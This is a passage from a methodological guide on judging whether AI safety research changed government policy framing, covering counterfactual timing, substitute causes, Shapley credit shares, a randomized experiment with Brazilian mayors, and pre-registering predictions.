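Suppose the unit published its new frame in March, and without the research would have published it eighteen months later, when a foreign summit would have forced it to. If the frame lasts ten years, the research made a difference to only the first year and a half, or 15% of that time. An investigator who credits the research with "the new frame" credits it with all ten years of effects.

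The value of those eighteen months depends on what happened during them. If the ministry tested six new models before release and found a serious fault in one, the gain includes avoiding whatever harm that fault would have done. If no important model came out, the ministry may have gained only some practice. An early start can also have lasting effects, for instance if other countries copy the ministry's tests. These effects can also be bad, because officials who act before they understand a danger may commit to a poor remedy.

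The investigator will rarely be sure of the alternative. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the unit would have changed at the same time without the research, a 0.5 chance that it would have changed eighteen months later, and a 0.2 chance that it would not have changed within the ten years. The expected gain is then:

> (0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.75 years

Almost three quarters of the expected gain comes from the possibility that the unit would never have changed, which is the hardest of the three to estimate. If that probability were 0.1 and the chance of no delay 0.4, the expected gain would fall to 1.75 years. Reporting the three possibilities separately is more honest than giving only the average.

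Delays also tend to come in jumps. If the ministry renews its strategy every three years, an argument that misses the deadline by a month may not be considered until the next renewal. A paper that sped up the debate by only a few weeks could therefore bring the policy forward by three years or have no effect on its timing.

For conceptual research, the most important possibility to consider may be that officials would have worried about AI without it, but about a different danger. Officials who had tried the chatbot but never encountered the papers might have decided that the danger was hackers stealing a model, and asked for better computer security. In the American case, officials became alarmed about hacking with little sign of help from safety research. In the British case, research did more to explain which danger ministers saw than when they saw it. An investigator who asked only whether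 officials would have become worried about AI would miss the research's effect on what they worried about.

### Causes with a substitute

A result is overdetermined when several causes are present and each is enough to produce it. Suppose the adviser's briefing and an executive's letter reached the unit on the same day, and either would have persuaded it. Removing just one of them would not change the result, so by that test neither made a difference. Yet the unit would have kept its old frame if both had been missing.

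The investigator should therefore test the two together as well as separately. The finding might be that the unit changed because it heard the argument, which it had from two sources. That would be strong evidence that the argument mattered, but it would give whoever paid for the briefing only weak evidence that the briefing made the difference.

Replaceability is a related problem, in which the substitute paper did not yet exist. Another author might have written much the same paper four months later. The first paper still caused the change, because it was the one officials read. But the funder's grant brought the change forward by at most four months, unless the delay would have made the unit miss its deadline. If the second author would otherwise have written the paper, the grant also freed that author to work on something else.

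It is easy to claim that a paper was replaceable, but that claim needs evidence too. The investigator can look for talks, drafts and grant applications from the same period that contain the same argument. Three groups working on it independently would suggest that it was about to appear anyway. If the idea had been available for ten years and nobody had developed it, a quick replacement is less likely. The substitute would also have had to reach the officials. If an adviser read the original only because he had studied with its author, he might not have read an equally good paper by a stranger.

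If the author was replaceable, the adviser and the executive may have been too. An investigator who asks whether the research was replaceable but doesn't ask the same about the other causes will underestimate how much the research mattered.

### A paper, an author and a field

An evaluator needs to make separate claims about a paper, its author and the field around them, because the absence of each would have had different effects. Without the paper that contains the port scenario, the adviser might have used another paper. Without its author, the unit would also have lost her talks and the students she taught. Without the field, perhaps nobody would have had the concept of loss of control.

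Suppose twenty papers made the argument equally well and the adviser happened to choose one. If that paper had not existed, he would have picked another, but without all twenty he would have had no argument. The field was therefore necessary even though no single paper was. It would be wrong to credit one paper on the grounds that the field mattered, or to dismiss the field because each paper was replaceable.

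The evidence needed also depends on whether the claim is about a paper, an author or a field. A copied mistake about the number of cranes can support a claim about one paper. A claim about an author needs records of meetings, drafts she sent and people she trained. A claim about a field needs evidence that its ideas were present in most of the routes to the officials, including those through companies. The British claim concerned a whole body of writing, so even a finding in its favour would not have shown which writing deserved the credit.

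Shares of credit need not add up to 100%, as the earlier example of the argument and the chatbot showed. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives another example, a light switch that works only with a power supply, good wiring and a working bulb. In the case of the briefing and the letter, where either was enough on its own, the shares add up to zero.

Funders can count the same result several times when they add up what organisations report. Ton and colleagues give the example of CDC, the British government's development finance institution, and partners that can raise private investment only with each other's help. Each could logically claim all of the money or none of it, and if they all claim the full amount, the total will be too high. In AI safety, if ten organisations each report the same changed strategy, it could look like ten successes.

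A funder who needs shares of credit that add up to 100% can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The funder considers adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause the average of what it added. The papers and the chatbot get 50% each if both were needed, and the briefing and the letter also get 50% each if either was enough alone. But losing one cause prevents the change in the first example and makes no difference in the second. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable way to divide credit, but a funder should not use it to predict what would happen if a grant ended.

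When several contributions are too entangled to separate, Ton and colleagues recommend evaluating them together. They also prefer to assess a type of work rather than the organisation that did it. For safety research, this could mean asking whether briefings based on detailed scenarios change how officials frame AI risk, whoever wrote the scenarios.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Experiments can show how readily officials act on research in general, which helps an investigator choose realistic probabilities. The most relevant study, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

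In one experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores where they lived. They could then give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a real study, and gave up about $36 worth on average. After seeing a result, they moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

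The other experiment measured policy. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session and left 937 uninvited. A Brazilian instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes on time. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached an official in 81% of them.

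In the uninvited group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Mayors who choose to attend may differ from those who don't, so Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaled up the difference of about 4 points to account for invited mayors who did not attend. The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from about zero to 21.

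The result is still encouraging for researchers, because a single short session seems to have changed what some governments did more than a year later. Only the mayors had been invited, but the tax officials' beliefs about the letters also became more accurate, so the information apparently spread within the municipality. An argument from the adviser's briefing could similarly reach colleagues who missed it.

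However, we can learn little about changes of frame from the size of the effect. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive. The mayors already wanted more tax revenue and used the studies to find a better way to get it, which is an instrumental use of research. To adopt a new frame for AI risk, officials would have to worry about something else, give someone new responsibility for it and perhaps confront powerful companies. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture research "gradually changing ways of thinking". They also cannot rule out that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well.

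A similar experiment on safety research would measure the effect of a briefing, not of the ideas in it, so it could also miss a large effect of the ideas if unbriefed officials heard the argument from others.

Even a perfect experiment leaves doubt about any single case. Suppose that, of 100 municipalities whose mayors attended, 42 use the letters, and that 32 would have used them without the session. If the session put nobody off, it made the difference in 10 of the 42, or about 24%. But it might have persuaded all 42 and put off the 32 that would otherwise have used the letters. The chance that it made the difference in any one municipality that uses them is therefore between 24% and 100%. *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, by Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, examines how far evidence about the steps between cause and effect can narrow such a range. In general, this evidence cannot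 reduce the range to a single number.

### What to record in advance

Much of the difficulty in the British and American cases comes from starting after the event. A research group that plans to brief a government unit next year can collect better evidence by recording now how its officials frame AI risk. Someone outside the group should code the unit's recent documents for danger, cause, responsible party and remedy, and ask a few officials open questions about what worries them, without mentioning the group's research. This baseline should also cover units that the group does not plan to brief, because they may later show what would have happened without the briefing.

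The group should also write dated predictions and leave a copy with someone who has no stake in the result. For example, a prediction might read, "By 30 June, an internal draft will hold developers responsible for loss of control. The probability is 0.5 if our briefing has an effect and 0.2 if it does not." If the draft appears, its likelihood ratio of 2.5 is already on record, so nobody can raise it afterwards. Independent forecasters could also estimate in advance when the unit would change its frame without the briefing. Their estimate may be poor, but it will be free of hindsight.

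Evaluators sometimes call smoking-gun evidence "love-to-see" and hoop-test evidence "hate-not-to-see", as Befani notes. Advocates rarely forget to list what they would love to see. For the briefing, the clues that would count against influence could include:

- nobody who drafts the strategy attends the briefing or receives the slides;
- later drafts still use "loss of control" to mean hackers taking over a system;
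- unbriefed units adopt the same frame at the same time;
- the new paragraphs follow a company submission that the unit received before the briefing.

During the year, the group should log whom it contacted, what it sent and how people responded, including those who were unconvinced. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, describes a Dutch programme that paid organisations to campaign for policy changes. Most reported counts, such as the number of laws changed or publications produced. Jelmer Kamstra, who wanted to improve the funding, would have learned more from an account of how the organisations' strategies had changed and what had gone wrong.

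If there are enough teams to brief, the group can also choose at random which to invite first, as Hjort and colleagues did with the mayors. This is worthwhile only if the teams not yet invited are unlikely to hear the argument from the others within a few weeks.

### When a full study is not worth the cost

A full study makes sense only if its result could change a decision. Suppose it costs £60,000 and has a 10% chance of changing a funder's mind about renewing a grant. If the grant is £100,000, the funder could save at most that amount, so the study is worth at most £10,000. For a £5 million programme, the same calculation gives up to £500,000.

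Checking first whether the work was big enough to matter can also save the cost of a full study. According to BetterEvaluation, completing the analysis may have little value if an important contribution is implausible. A single blog post that no official is known to have seen would rarely pass this check. A full study is also poor value if the crucial records are closed and the officials will not talk, or if the funder insists on a percentage for the research's contribution that no evidence could support.

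There are cheaper ways to do this analysis. Dart distinguishes three levels of rigour for claims about research, each needing more money and expertise than the last. The "what else test" belongs to the lowest level. In *Using contribution analysis to evaluate the impacts of research on policy*, Riley, Kernoghan and colleagues (2018) aim for a "good enough" analysis of this kind of influence. Ton suggests concentrating on "causal hotspots", the parts of a theory of change that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider is most likely to challenge. For the strategy unit, that would probably mean checking whether the officials believed the argument and spending almost nothing on proving that the papers existed.

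Befani expects an evaluation with explicit probabilities to cost little more than an ordinary case study, though few evaluators have experience with the method. A funder who cannot afford either kind of study should still pay for the baseline and the log of contacts, which might take a few days of work. If the research later seems to have mattered, it will be too late to interview the officials before the briefing.
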